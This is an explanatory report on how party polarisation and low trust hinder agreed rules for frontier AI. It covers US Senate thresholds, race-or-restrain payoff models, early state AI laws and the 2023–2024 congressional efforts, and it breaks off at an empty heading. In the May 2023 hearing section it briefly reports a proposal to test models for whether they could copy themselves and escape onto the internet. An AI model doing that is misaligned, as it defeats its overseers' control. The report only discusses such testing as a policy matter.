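# Political polarisation and low trust as obstacles to coordinated governance of advanced AI

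## Polarisation, trust and what agreed AI rules require

Political polarisation is the widening distance between a country's parties, and low trust is the expectation that other people, institutions or governments will not keep their word. Both get in the way of common rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These rules mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, called frontier developers. A rule might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report serious incidents to a government, or hold off on building some kinds of system.

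Rules like these need agreement both within and between countries. Within a country, enough of each party has to support a law for it to pass and survive the next election. Governments also have to agree with each other, so that none falls behind a less restrained rival. Failure to agree at home makes a country's promises abroad less credible. A foreign government weighing an offer from Washington has to consider who will be in office when the promise has to be kept. If the opposition already talks of tearing up the agreement, the offer is worth less, however sincere the president is.

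The nuclear deal with Iran is the obvious example. In 2015, while President Barack Obama's administration was still negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, 47 Republican senators wrote directly to Iran's leaders. *An Open Letter to the Leaders of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, published by Senator Tom Cotton's office, warned that the next president could revoke any deal Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen". The Belfer Center's *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders* reports that Obama accused the signatories of making "common cause with the hardliners in Iran". The senators were right about the law, and Donald Trump's first administration withdrew from the deal.

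In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, the political scientist Rachel Myrick (2026) argues that the approaching 2016 Republican primary gave members of Congress a reason to wreck the talks. The moderate Republicans whose support many in the White House had expected did not provide it. This runs against the expectation that division at home helps a democracy bargain, since a president can credibly tell the other side that Congress will never accept the current terms, and so get better ones. Whether a less divided Congress would have produced a lasting deal is, as she says, a thought experiment.

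### Kinds of polarisation, and party cues

Political scientists distinguish issue polarisation from affective polarisation. Issue polarisation, which Myrick calls ideological, occurs when the parties' positions on an issue move apart and each party's members become more alike in their views. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, whatever the issue. *The origins and consequences of affective polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes Democrats and Republicans who call each other hypocritical, selfish and closed-minded and do not want to socialise across party lines.

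Partisan hostility and disagreement over policy can each exist without the other. A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that some polls find American voters agreeing on many policies, even though some scholars think the country is on the brink of civil war. A senator may agree with the other party about a bill and still oppose it to deny that party a victory. So a poll in which most Republicans and most Democrats favour safety testing for AI models is weak evidence that Congress will require it.

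A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that tells its supporters what to think about an unfamiliar issue. Cues should matter a lot for AI, because most voters have had no reason to form a settled view on questions such as whether a developer should publish its safety plans. The nearest experimental evidence in this literature comes from foreign policy. Before the 2024 presidential election, Myrick gave 4,000 Americans hypothetical crises with a foreign adversary. Half read that President Kamala Harris had responded in a certain way, and half read that President Trump had responded in the same way. People tended to approve of the response if the president was from their own party and disapprove if not, and this tendency was stronger among strong partisans. The result shows that a policy's content can matter less to people than who is behind it. However, the experiment varied who acted,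 which is a blunter signal than a leader explaining a new subject, and people may rally to a president more readily in a crisis than over a technical statute.

A party-line vote on an AI bill could therefore have different causes that call for different remedies. If the parties disagree about liability for developers, a compromise on liability might win votes. If they agree about liability but dislike each other, rewriting the clause will not help, but joint sponsorship might. If leaders have not yet spoken, the bill's timing and framing matter a lot, because some features of a proposal set off party conflict where there was none before.

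Polarisation also varies by subject. Myrick finds that the United States is less divided over foreign policy than South Korea, Taiwan or Israel, and that there is still agreement in Congress on sanctions, defence spending and investment in technological competitiveness. The agreement on competitiveness is awkward for anyone who wants restraint on AI. The two parties agree most easily on staying ahead of a rival power, and that consensus can speed up an AI race as well as help to govern it.

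### Public trust and strategic trust

"Low trust" similarly has two meanings. One is low public trust, where citizens have little confidence in institutions such as legislatures, regulators, courts and companies. This can increase or reduce support for AI rules. Someone who distrusts AI companies may want a regulator to watch them, while someone who distrusts the regulator may not want one at all, and the same person can easily distrust both.

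Strategic trust is one government's estimate of how likely another is to keep an agreement, regardless of how friendly the two are. A government can expect a hostile neighbour to comply because cheating would be easy to spot, and doubt that a friendly one will because its politics change every four years.

There is some evidence that polarisation in the United States lowers trust abroad, though it comes from members of the public rather than a government. Myrick (2022), in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom in October 2018. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree on policy, another read that they increasingly dislike each other, and a control group read neither. All three groups then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

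Reading about policy disagreement made people about 7 percentage points more likely to reject the idea that the United States would be a reliable future partner, and less willing to join it in future international agreements. It had no clear effect on whether they expected the United States to defend Britain or keep its existing commitments. Reading about mutual dislike had no statistically significant effect on any outcome.

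The experiment tentatively suggests that foreigners care more about whether policy will flip when the White House changes hands than about whether American politicians get on. That would be moderately good news for AI, since two parties can agree on a position without liking each other any better. The effects are small (0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations), and the difference between the two treatments is less certain than the headline result implies. On the four statements about partnership and leadership, the difference is about 0.12 to 0.18 points, which is less than two standard errors in each case, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors. Britain is also a close ally. Myrick expects larger effects where ties are weaker, which is plausible, but the experiment does not test this, and a British survey panel is very different from a rival's intelligence service.

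### The votes that US rules need

The US Constitution and the Senate's own rules create several points at which a minority can stop a measure. Neither party comes near most of these thresholds by itself. Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the elections of November 2026 and will hold 56 of 100 from January 2027, according to Scripps News' *Senate Democrats stick with Schumer despite leadership challenge*. They will control the House of Representatives too, for the last two years of Trump's term, as CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* reports. Even so, this is what they would need:

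| Step | Votes required | Republican senators needed by 56 united Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| End debate on most bills | 60 of 100 senators | 4 |
| Override a president's veto | Two-thirds of both chambers (67 senators if all vote) | 11 |
| Approve a treaty | Two-thirds of senators present (67 if all are present) | 11 |
| Issue an executive order | None; the president acts alone | Not applicable |

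The 60-vote figure comes from the filibuster, the practice of using unlimited debate to keep a bill from a vote. The U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture* dates the current threshold to 1975, when senators lowered it from two-thirds of those voting to three-fifths of the whole chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that most bills can be filibustered at least twice, first on the motion to take the bill up and then on the bill itself. A senator can now simply object instead of giving a long speech, and 41 senators can then hold a bill indefinitely.

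Urgency does not guarantee that a bill passes either. In November 2025, 36 days into a federal government shutdown, the Senate had failed 14 times to pass a funding bill, even though Republicans held 53 seats (Mason, Slattery and Morgan, 2025, *Senate Republicans brush off Trump's push to end filibuster*). Budget bills can avoid the filibuster threshold through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, but strict rules limit what these bills may contain.

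The 60-vote threshold also helps laws last. One party rarely holds 60 seats, so the threshold forces some bipartisan legislating, as KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026) points out. A later majority normally needs the same 60 votes to repeal a law, so a federal AI statute, though hard to pass, would also be hard to undo.

That holds only as long as the filibuster rule does, and 51 senators can change it by setting a new precedent. Trump spent much of 2026 urging Republicans to do so. On 1 December the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said his caucus would discuss the matter, as quoted in *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement* (2026), a piece from the conservative outlet RedState. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, expects nothing decisive before the 2028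 election. The reasoning seems sound, because Trump keeps his veto until January 2029 and Democrats who abolished the filibuster now would mostly pass bills that he would veto. A smaller plan from Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, needs 67 votes and would keep the 60-vote threshold but let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority.

Treaties are the hardest agreements to approve. The president submits the text to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee may report it to the full chamber or decline to act. If it reaches the floor, two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify it. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) adds that treaties, unlike bills, stay before the Senate from one Congress to the next, so one can remain there for years without formally failing. A president can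 instead seek ordinary majorities in both chambers for an international agreement, which in practice requires 60 senators, or sign an executive agreement without a vote. Myrick observes that presidents increasingly avoid the treaty process, and the commitments they make this way are easier to leave.

The domestic counterpart is the executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so polarisation there cannot block it. But it can direct agencies only within powers already granted by the Constitution or existing statutes, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. Orders are therefore a tempting way to regulate AI when Congress is divided, but they are poorly suited to making lasting rules. Each party can also come to treat cancelling the other's order as a first priority.

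When Congress does nothing, the 50 states can still legislate. Congress can displace state laws through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. It can set a floor, which is a national minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. It can also displace state rules without putting any federal duties in their place. An executive order ordinarily cannot repeal a state statute by itself. A party that wants fewer AI rules therefore cannot rely on deadlock in Washington, because deadlock leaves the states free to legislate, and removing their laws takes the same 60 Senate votes as passing a federal safety law.

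### Two countries deciding whether to race

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of distrust between countries. Two countries each choose to restrain their development of AI or to race, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other country faces the same table.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
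| Race | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both governments. Let p be one government's estimate of the chance that the other will show restraint. Restraint then brings 4p on average, since it yields 4 if the other government also holds back and nothing otherwise. Racing yields 3 if the other holds back and 2 if it races, which averages 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint does at least as well only if 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p ≥ 2/3. A government that is 60 per cent confident that its rival will hold back will therefore race, even though it would much prefer mutual restraint, and its rival may be reasoning the same way.

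If a country that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged, racing is better whether the other side restrains (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). The expected payoff from racing is then 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Restraint would match that only at p = 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

If the payoff is 3, the obstacle is distrust. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Anything that raises p above two-thirds solves it, including verification, which lets each side check the other's compliance. A payoff of 5 makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, where the obstacle is the incentives. Even a government certain that the other side would hold back would do better by racing, getting 5 instead of 4. An agreement could then work only by changing the payoffs, for instance through penalties heavy enough to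 make racing alone unprofitable.

Researchers disagree about which of these games AI resembles. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, because the race is so dangerous that even a country sure of winning should prefer that nobody run it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), using payoffs close to those in the table above: 5 each if neither country races, 3 for a lone racer, 0 for a lone restrainer, and between 0 and 3 if both race. With these payoffs, the confidence each country needs that the other will hold back is always below 60 per cent.

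The argument depends entirely on the payoff from racing alone. These papers set it at 3, but a government that expects the winner to gain lasting dominance at tolerable risk will set it at 5, and algebra can't settle that disagreement. One such government is enough to start a race. If the other country would prefer mutual restraint but knows that its rival will race regardless, its own best reply is to race.

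Strategic trust also covers what a winner would do with its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. The paper concludes that adversaries who were already very confident they would be trampled would be hard to convince, and those still uncertain considerably easier. In the illustration, a believable promise would raise the payoff of being left behind. Raising that payoff from 0 to 1 lowers the required p from two-thirds to one-half.

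The same example shows how domestic division can undermine an agreement. Suppose a foreign government is 90 per cent sure that the current US administration would keep an agreement. It thinks the opposition has an even chance of winning the next presidential election, and a 60 per cent chance of pulling out if it wins. It therefore puts the chance that the US keeps the agreement for the whole period at 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.63, which is just under the threshold, so it races. If both US parties had backed the agreement, and the chance of a new opposition president pulling out were only 10 per cent, the estimate would be about 0.86, with the same 90 per cent confidence in the current administration.

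### Four tests of durability

American agreement on AI would have to last to play that role. In the US cases, cross-party consensus means that substantial parts of both parties support the same measure, not just that they agree AI poses a problem. Consensus counts as durable if it survives detailed proposals, a change of the party in office, organised money and rising public attention. These four tests are this report's own and do not come from the political science literature.

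Many agreements are likely to fail when proposals become detailed. A senator can easily say that AI needs guardrails, but a bill has to specify who pays, which agency enforces it, who may sue and whether it overrides state laws. Each of these decisions gives someone a reason to withdraw support.

A change of the party in office shows whether a policy had the parties' support or only the previous president's. Executive orders are less likely than statutes to survive such a change, for the arithmetic reasons given above.

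Organised money means companies, donors and advocacy groups that spend to make a position politically risky. In US elections, much of this money moves through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The spending can have an effect without persuading anyone about AI. A legislator who has watched a colleague lose a primary after heavy spending may avoid taking the same position, even without meeting a lobbyist.

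The effect of rising public attention is the hardest of the four to predict. When few voters follow an issue, members of both parties can work on it together without their leaders taking much notice. Once many voters follow it, leaders have a reason to take a position that differs from the other side's, which is roughly what happened with the Iran negotiations as the 2016 primary approached. But attention can also make inaction embarrassing, and a leader who publicly opposes what voters in both parties want is taking a risk.

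## Early AI laws in US state legislatures, 2019–2022

Between 2019 and 2022, a few American states passed laws on the use of AI in bail decisions, hiring, insurance and policing. Few voters were likely to be following the subject, because ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI an everyday topic of political argument, came out only in November 2022.

Party conflict over the state laws that imposed rules on AI between 2019 and 2022 ranged from none in Idaho to a straight party-line vote in Colorado. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) tried to explain why. They surveyed state legislators, then traced the history of five of the six laws, treating the two from Illinois as one case. They left out Alabama's law on facial recognition because they could not get enough records. They also set aside 13 enacted measures that promoted AI or education about it, or set up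 bodies to study it, because these gave the parties less to fight over.

### What legislators wanted

A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 drew replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of just under 2 per cent. Of those who replied, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73 per cent called its social and ethical risks a major concern. About 96 per cent agreed that AI needs careful management, a statement that is easy to agree with because it doesn't commit anyone to a specific policy.

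The parties disagreed about how much of this the government should do. Formal regulation appealed to 67 per cent of Democrats but only 38 per cent of Republicans. Most other Republicans wanted governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without formally regulating it, and 8 per cent would have let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. Opinion on particular uses of AI was just as uneven:

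| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The question's wording may explain some of the gap on policing. Before answering, respondents read that civil rights groups and some researchers think predictive policing increases arrests in minority neighbourhoods. The question about self-driving cars mentioned only malfunctions and hacking. Some legislators may have been reacting to the civil rights groups as much as to the software. That can't explain the gap on autonomous weapons, because the concerns mentioned in that question were danger and an arms race.

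The sample is also small, with roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups of that size, a gap between the parties has to reach about 17 points to be distinguishable from chance (a rough calculation that assumes everyone answered). The gaps on formal regulation and government capacity are large enough. But Jacobson and colleagues also report no significant difference between the parties on whether to regulate now, and a survey this small could easily miss a real difference of 10 points. The totals are less reliable than the comparisons between parties, because people who answer an unsolicited email about AI policy probably care more about AI than their colleagues do. Nobody from California or Texas took part.

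### From Idaho to Colorado

Idaho's law concerned pretrial risk assessment tools, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend if released before trial. Greg Chaney, a Republican representative, proposed requiring any such tool to be "free of bias". In committee, Representative Hartgen denied that the tools had the racial bias the bill's supporters described. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers, called bias in algorithms a theoretical problem and said the real injustice was the existing bail system, which the tools would help replace. The bill narrowly got out of committee.

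Chaney then changed the bill. The Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019) replaced the original text with a requirement that the tools be transparent. MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* reports that the final law lets the public inspect the records used to build and validate a tool, and lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores. According to the Idaho Legislature's official record, the House passed the amended bill 66–2, with Hartgen in favour. The Senate passed a further amended version 33–0, and the House approved that version 60–0.

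Supporters had different reasons for wanting the law. ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) backed the bill because of concerns about racial bias. The American Bail Coalition, which helped draft it, represents companies that insure bail bonds, and these companies stood to lose business if software led courts to release more people without bail. Chaney, the bill's sponsor, told MuckRock that he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones, and hoped that outsiders could now expose any bias. He kept his aim, but as a compromise, the law does not require anyone in Idaho to show that a tool is fair before using it.

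Illinois passed its first law on AI in hiring the same year. Companies that used AI to assess video interviews had to notify applicants and get their consent. The local business lobby supported the bill. In one House committee, two of the three witnesses who registered support represented the Chamber of Commerce. The bill passed with votes from both parties.

Two years later, Illinois legislators considered an amendment for employers that relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person. It would require these employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires to a state agency. The amendment contained no enforcement provisions, and one Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". Others thought it an unacceptable burden on small businesses. A small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against it, weakening the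 consensus only slightly.

The consensus collapsed in Colorado over a 2021 insurance bill. Plural Policy's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) summarises the act as a ban on unfair discrimination based on race, sex, disability and other traits, including through algorithms and outside data. Claims Journal (2021) reports that the state's insurance commissioner, Michael Conway, said his department lacked the resources to audit insurers' algorithms, and that the bill would make insurers run "stress tests" and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against the bill or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it.

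LegiScan's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) lists 25 sponsors for the bill, all Democrats. The bill passed its Senate committee 4–3, the House 41–23, and the Senate 19–13 on the final vote.

In 2022, a year later, the same legislature took up a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition technology by police and public schools, set interim rules for its use and created a working group to write permanent ones. The bill was tougher than anything in the Illinois laws, yet Republicans split, and some of the loudest opponents of the insurance bill voted for it. All six academics who gave evidence supported the bill. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition. The state's police chiefs supported a pause.

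### Partisan triggers and subsystem shopping

Jacobson and colleagues argue that four features of a proposal can set off party conflict over a new issue: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for and against the bill, and which policy area it belongs to. They call these features partisan triggers.

Race is their main example of a problem definition that divides the parties. Legislators from both parties could support transparency or privacy, partly because "black box" software seemed like a new problem on which neither party had a position, whereas both already had positions on the older problem of racial discrimination. Republicans could easily accept notification and consent as policy tools, but found reporting requirements and new government powers harder to accept.

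The survey offers some evidence that it matters who testifies. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did as a group to listen to on AI. But on AI's ethical and social implications, legislators from both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups on average. The academics who testified in the Colorado facial recognition hearings may therefore have given some Republicans a reason to support the bill when a civil rights group could not.

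Political scientists use the term policy subsystem for an established area, such as education or criminal justice, with its own regular participants, arguments and party loyalties. Jacobson and colleagues argue that AI had no subsystem of its own in 2019, so a bill's supporters could attach it to whichever one gave it the best chance. They call this subsystem shopping. It resembles venue shopping, in which advocates look for the committee, court or agency most likely to side with them, but in subsystem shopping they change what people understand the bill to be about.

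In Idaho, for instance, an ACLU representative told the committee about a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some legislators who had opposed the bill became interested. They could now see it as a bill about government relying on software it could not explain, and set aside the argument over bail. The Colorado facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which may have kept it from becoming another fight about policing. However, the research includes little evidence that anyone combined schools and police for that reason.

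Five laws are too few to separate the effects of four triggers. When Chaney dropped "bias" from the Idaho bill, he also dropped the difficult requirement to prove that a system was free of it, so the definition of the problem and the policy tool changed together. In Illinois they also changed together, but in the opposite direction. Colorado's two bills differed in their subject, witnesses and policy tools, and in whether they restricted businesses or the government. The facial recognition bill is also evidence against the idea that tough policy tools reliably divide the parties.

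A simpler explanation, that Republicans opposed AI rules when established local businesses did, fits all five votes about as well. Bail insurers wanted the Idaho law, and the Chamber of Commerce accepted the first Illinois one. Insurers fought the Colorado bill that passed on party lines, while Clearview AI had few local allies the following year. The researchers make part of this argument themselves, noting that an industry threatened by AI may ask for regulation and often has better lobbyists than a young AI company. They expect this advantage to shrink as developers learn to lobby in all 50 states. If business opposition mattered most, careful wording would do little to help a bill that well-organised AI companies were determined to stop.

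### Pseudo-consensus

Even in Idaho and Illinois, the parties may have agreed less than the votes suggest. Jacobson and colleagues suspect a pseudo-consensus, in which both parties vote for a weak rule because they expect different things to follow from it. A Democrat may see notification as a first step towards stronger regulation, while a Republican may see it as an easy way to prevent stronger regulation and give the use of AI in hiring the state's implicit approval. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, worried that notification alone might do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI.

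The second Illinois vote comes closest to testing the theory, because legislators in the same state voted on a more demanding proposal on the same subject. Some Republicans withdrew their support, as the theory predicts, but most of the agreement seems to have survived. The rest of the argument depends on guesses about motives, which voting records cannot settle. The suspicion is still reasonable and, if correct, would be one reason agreements break down when proposals become detailed.

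The choice of cases makes early cooperation look easier than it was. The study covers only laws that passed, as the researchers acknowledge, so it cannot show how often a partisan trigger stopped a bill from passing. In every case, one party controlled the legislature and could have passed its bill without help. The minority risks little by voting for a bill that will pass anyway, and the majority has less reason to weaken the bill to win votes. In the US Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, passage usually depends on the minority's support. None of the five laws dealt with frontier AI, and legislators debated all of them before ChatGPT was released.

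### Party voting on other state AI bills

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, collected over 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls between 2019 and 2022. They divided the bills into those that protected consumers from AI, including from algorithmic discrimination, and the rest, which were mostly about economic development. Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for consumer protection bills. Party made no clear difference to votes on the other bills.

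This fits the claim that discrimination divides the parties, and suggests the division was still mild. In the model, a Democrat has a 99.8 per cent chance of voting for a consumer protection bill and a Republican has an 84 per cent chance. Bills that reach a final vote usually pass, so both figures are probably higher than support for such bills in general. The two studies are also not independent, since both draw on the same national database of state legislation and include Colorado's facial recognition law.

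Parinandi and colleagues also report that AI votes began the period less partisan than the average state roll call and ended it more partisan. This finding is weaker than it looks. The formula printed in their footnotes compares how united each party was without accounting for which way it voted. If every Democrat votes yes, the score is the same whether every Republican votes yes or no. That may be a misprint, but even if it is, there were only 32 roll calls over four years, so a handful of votes like the one on insurance in Colorado could shift the trend.

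Figures for later years mostly count sponsors instead of votes. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counts 260 AI measures introduced in 2025, of which Democrats sponsored 173, Republicans 84 and the two parties together three. The trade publication PYMNTS, reporting on the same analysis, adds that bills against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material often had support from both parties, while other subjects divided them. But sponsorship is a poor guide to how legislators will vote. Idaho's bill had a Republican sponsor and ended with no votes against it.

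Cooperation in the states also seems to have lasted. Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) describes legislators from both parties working together to regulate AI while Congress remained deadlocked. In *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) reviews 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025 and sees a growing national consensus in favour of transparency, safety and accountability.

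Hayden's evidence is a list of 276 enacted laws, without a breakdown of votes by party, and most of those laws placed few requirements on AI companies. Of these, 82 covered deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered content that shows real people doing or saying things they did not. Another 85 dealt with the government's own use of AI or set up committees and task forces. Only 33, from 12 states, contained rules specifically for companies and others that develop or deploy AI. They include New York's law on frontier developers, and such laws have since become a target for federal preemption. Legislators can vote to ban sexual deepfakes without deciding whether a frontier developer should face penalties for releasing an unsafe model.

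## Congress's cross-party work on AI, 2023–2024

Between January 2023 and January 2025, Democrats controlled the US Senate and Republicans controlled the House, so no AI bill could become law without votes from both parties. Members of both parties worked together to hold hearings, draft a licensing scheme and publish two joint reports, but Congress passed no law that placed safety duties on frontier developers.

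Some of this cooperation predated ChatGPT. Members of both parties formed an AI caucus in the House in 2017 and another in the Senate in 2019. A caucus is an informal group of members who share an interest, and it has no power to advance bills. In July 2023 the leaders of both caucuses introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would give academic researchers computing power and data that only large companies could otherwise afford. Many of the people who led the later work came from the caucuses, including Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican.

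### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing an AI imitation of his own voice. The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, called the hearing "a critical first step towards understanding what Congress should do" (Fortune, 2023).

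In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), senators repeatedly expressed regret about social media. Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment". Lindsey Graham, a Republican, gave the example of a mother who cannot sue after an app ignores her complaints and her bullied child dies. He blamed Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post.

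John Kennedy, another Republican, asked each witness for specific rules. Altman wanted an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors to check compliance. Marcus suggested a safety review like the one for new medicines, plus an agency able to recall products. Montgomery preferred rules for particular high-risk uses, enforced by existing regulators, although she later accepted that a specialised agency might be needed.

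The senators' disagreements cut across party lines. Graham wanted a licensing agency and compared AI to nuclear power stations, which nobody may build without a licence. Peter Welch, a Democrat, agreed with him. Hawley thought agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and wanted to let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and scientists. Kennedy was unsure about reviewing models before release and worried that Congress might rush to regulate something it did not understand.

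There was little polarisation over AI in that room because neither party had a settled position, but no single plan had a majority. A member who wants lawsuits and a member who wants licences can agree that Congress must act and still vote against each other's bills.

Nobody had settled which models would need a licence. When the Democrat Jon Ossoff pressed him, Altman said the easiest line to draw was the amount of computing used to train a model, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He also told Mazie Hirono, another Democrat, that the licences were meant for future systems, not for what current models could do. OpenAI could therefore support licensing in 2023 without giving up much.

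### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a plan for an AI law on 8 September 2023. It combined the licensing body that Graham and Welch had wanted with the lawsuits that Hawley had wanted. The text, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, has five parts:

- **Licensing.** Companies developing advanced general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as the example, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence they would have to manage risks, test models before release, govern their data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit them.
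- **Liability.** The oversight body and private individuals could take companies to court over breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI.
- **National security.** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries.
- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose information about training data, accuracy and safety. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI, and a public database would record serious incidents.
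- **Consumers and children.** People would be told when AI made a decision against them and could ask for a human review. Strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

The framework set out specific duties but was vague about how to impose them. It set no size threshold for the models it covered, specified no penalties, and did not say whether the federal scheme would override state laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *Oversight of AI* that the right to sue could bring "a spate of lawsuits", which suggests why businesses would have opposed the framework.

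Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), but no licensing bill followed that year. He and Hawley had already introduced a much shorter bill to remove any Section 230 protection from generative AI. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected. Hawley and Blumenthal kept working together, and Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a later bill of theirs that would require evaluation of the largest models.

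### The AI Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

The Senate's Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, ran a separate effort with Heinrich, Rounds and the Republican Todd Young. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) describes a series of off-the-record briefings followed by nine "AI Insight Forums" from September to December 2023. After a general opening session, the forums covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, safety risks, and national security.

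At the forums, which were closed to the press and public, senators moderated debates among experts rather than questioning witnesses as they would at an ordinary public hearing. In *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the four senators of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group explain that they wanted an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts could challenge each other candidly. They later published the attendance lists and links to written statements, but not a transcript.

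More than 150 experts took part in the forums. Of the 31 people listed for the first forum, 15 came from technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Three led labour unions and three came from civil rights groups. Later sessions were more mixed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a strong opponent of AI regulation, sat on the same panel as Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

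Hawley refused to attend the first forum and complained that the Senate was taking private advice from monopolists. The Democrat Elizabeth Warren also objected to the meeting being closed. Schumer said afterwards that he had asked everyone in the room whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and that everyone raised their hand. The question was too general to reveal much, as was the statement that AI needs careful management, with which 96 per cent of state legislators had agreed.

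The working group published its roadmap on 15 May 2024, one day short of a year after the Altman hearing. It is much less demanding than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework:

| Question | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Senate roadmap, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new independent body would license developers | Committees should "consider" a system of rules based on what models can do |
| Testing before release | Developers must test to get a licence | Companies should test voluntarily; committees should work out when a requirement would be justified |
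| Liability | People could sue, without Section 230 as a defence | Committees should consider whether new or clearer standards are needed |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory, with a public database | Committees should explore whether an information-sharing centre is needed |
| Public spending on AI | No figure | At least $32 billion a year outside defence |

The group approvingly cited six pending Senate bills by number. These would fund research computing and prize competitions, let small firms spend government-backed loans on software, measure AI's effect on jobs, and look for gaps in financial regulation. None of those provisions would have restricted a frontier developer. The senators also supported a comprehensive federal privacy law, which Congress had failed to pass for years.

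IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the roadmap. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* pointed out that the four senators had left most of the bill-writing to the committees. They had some reason to, since AI fell under several committees and the group had always described its job as helping them. But the committees could have begun that work a year earlier, and the roadmap gave them few decisions to build on.

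### The House task force

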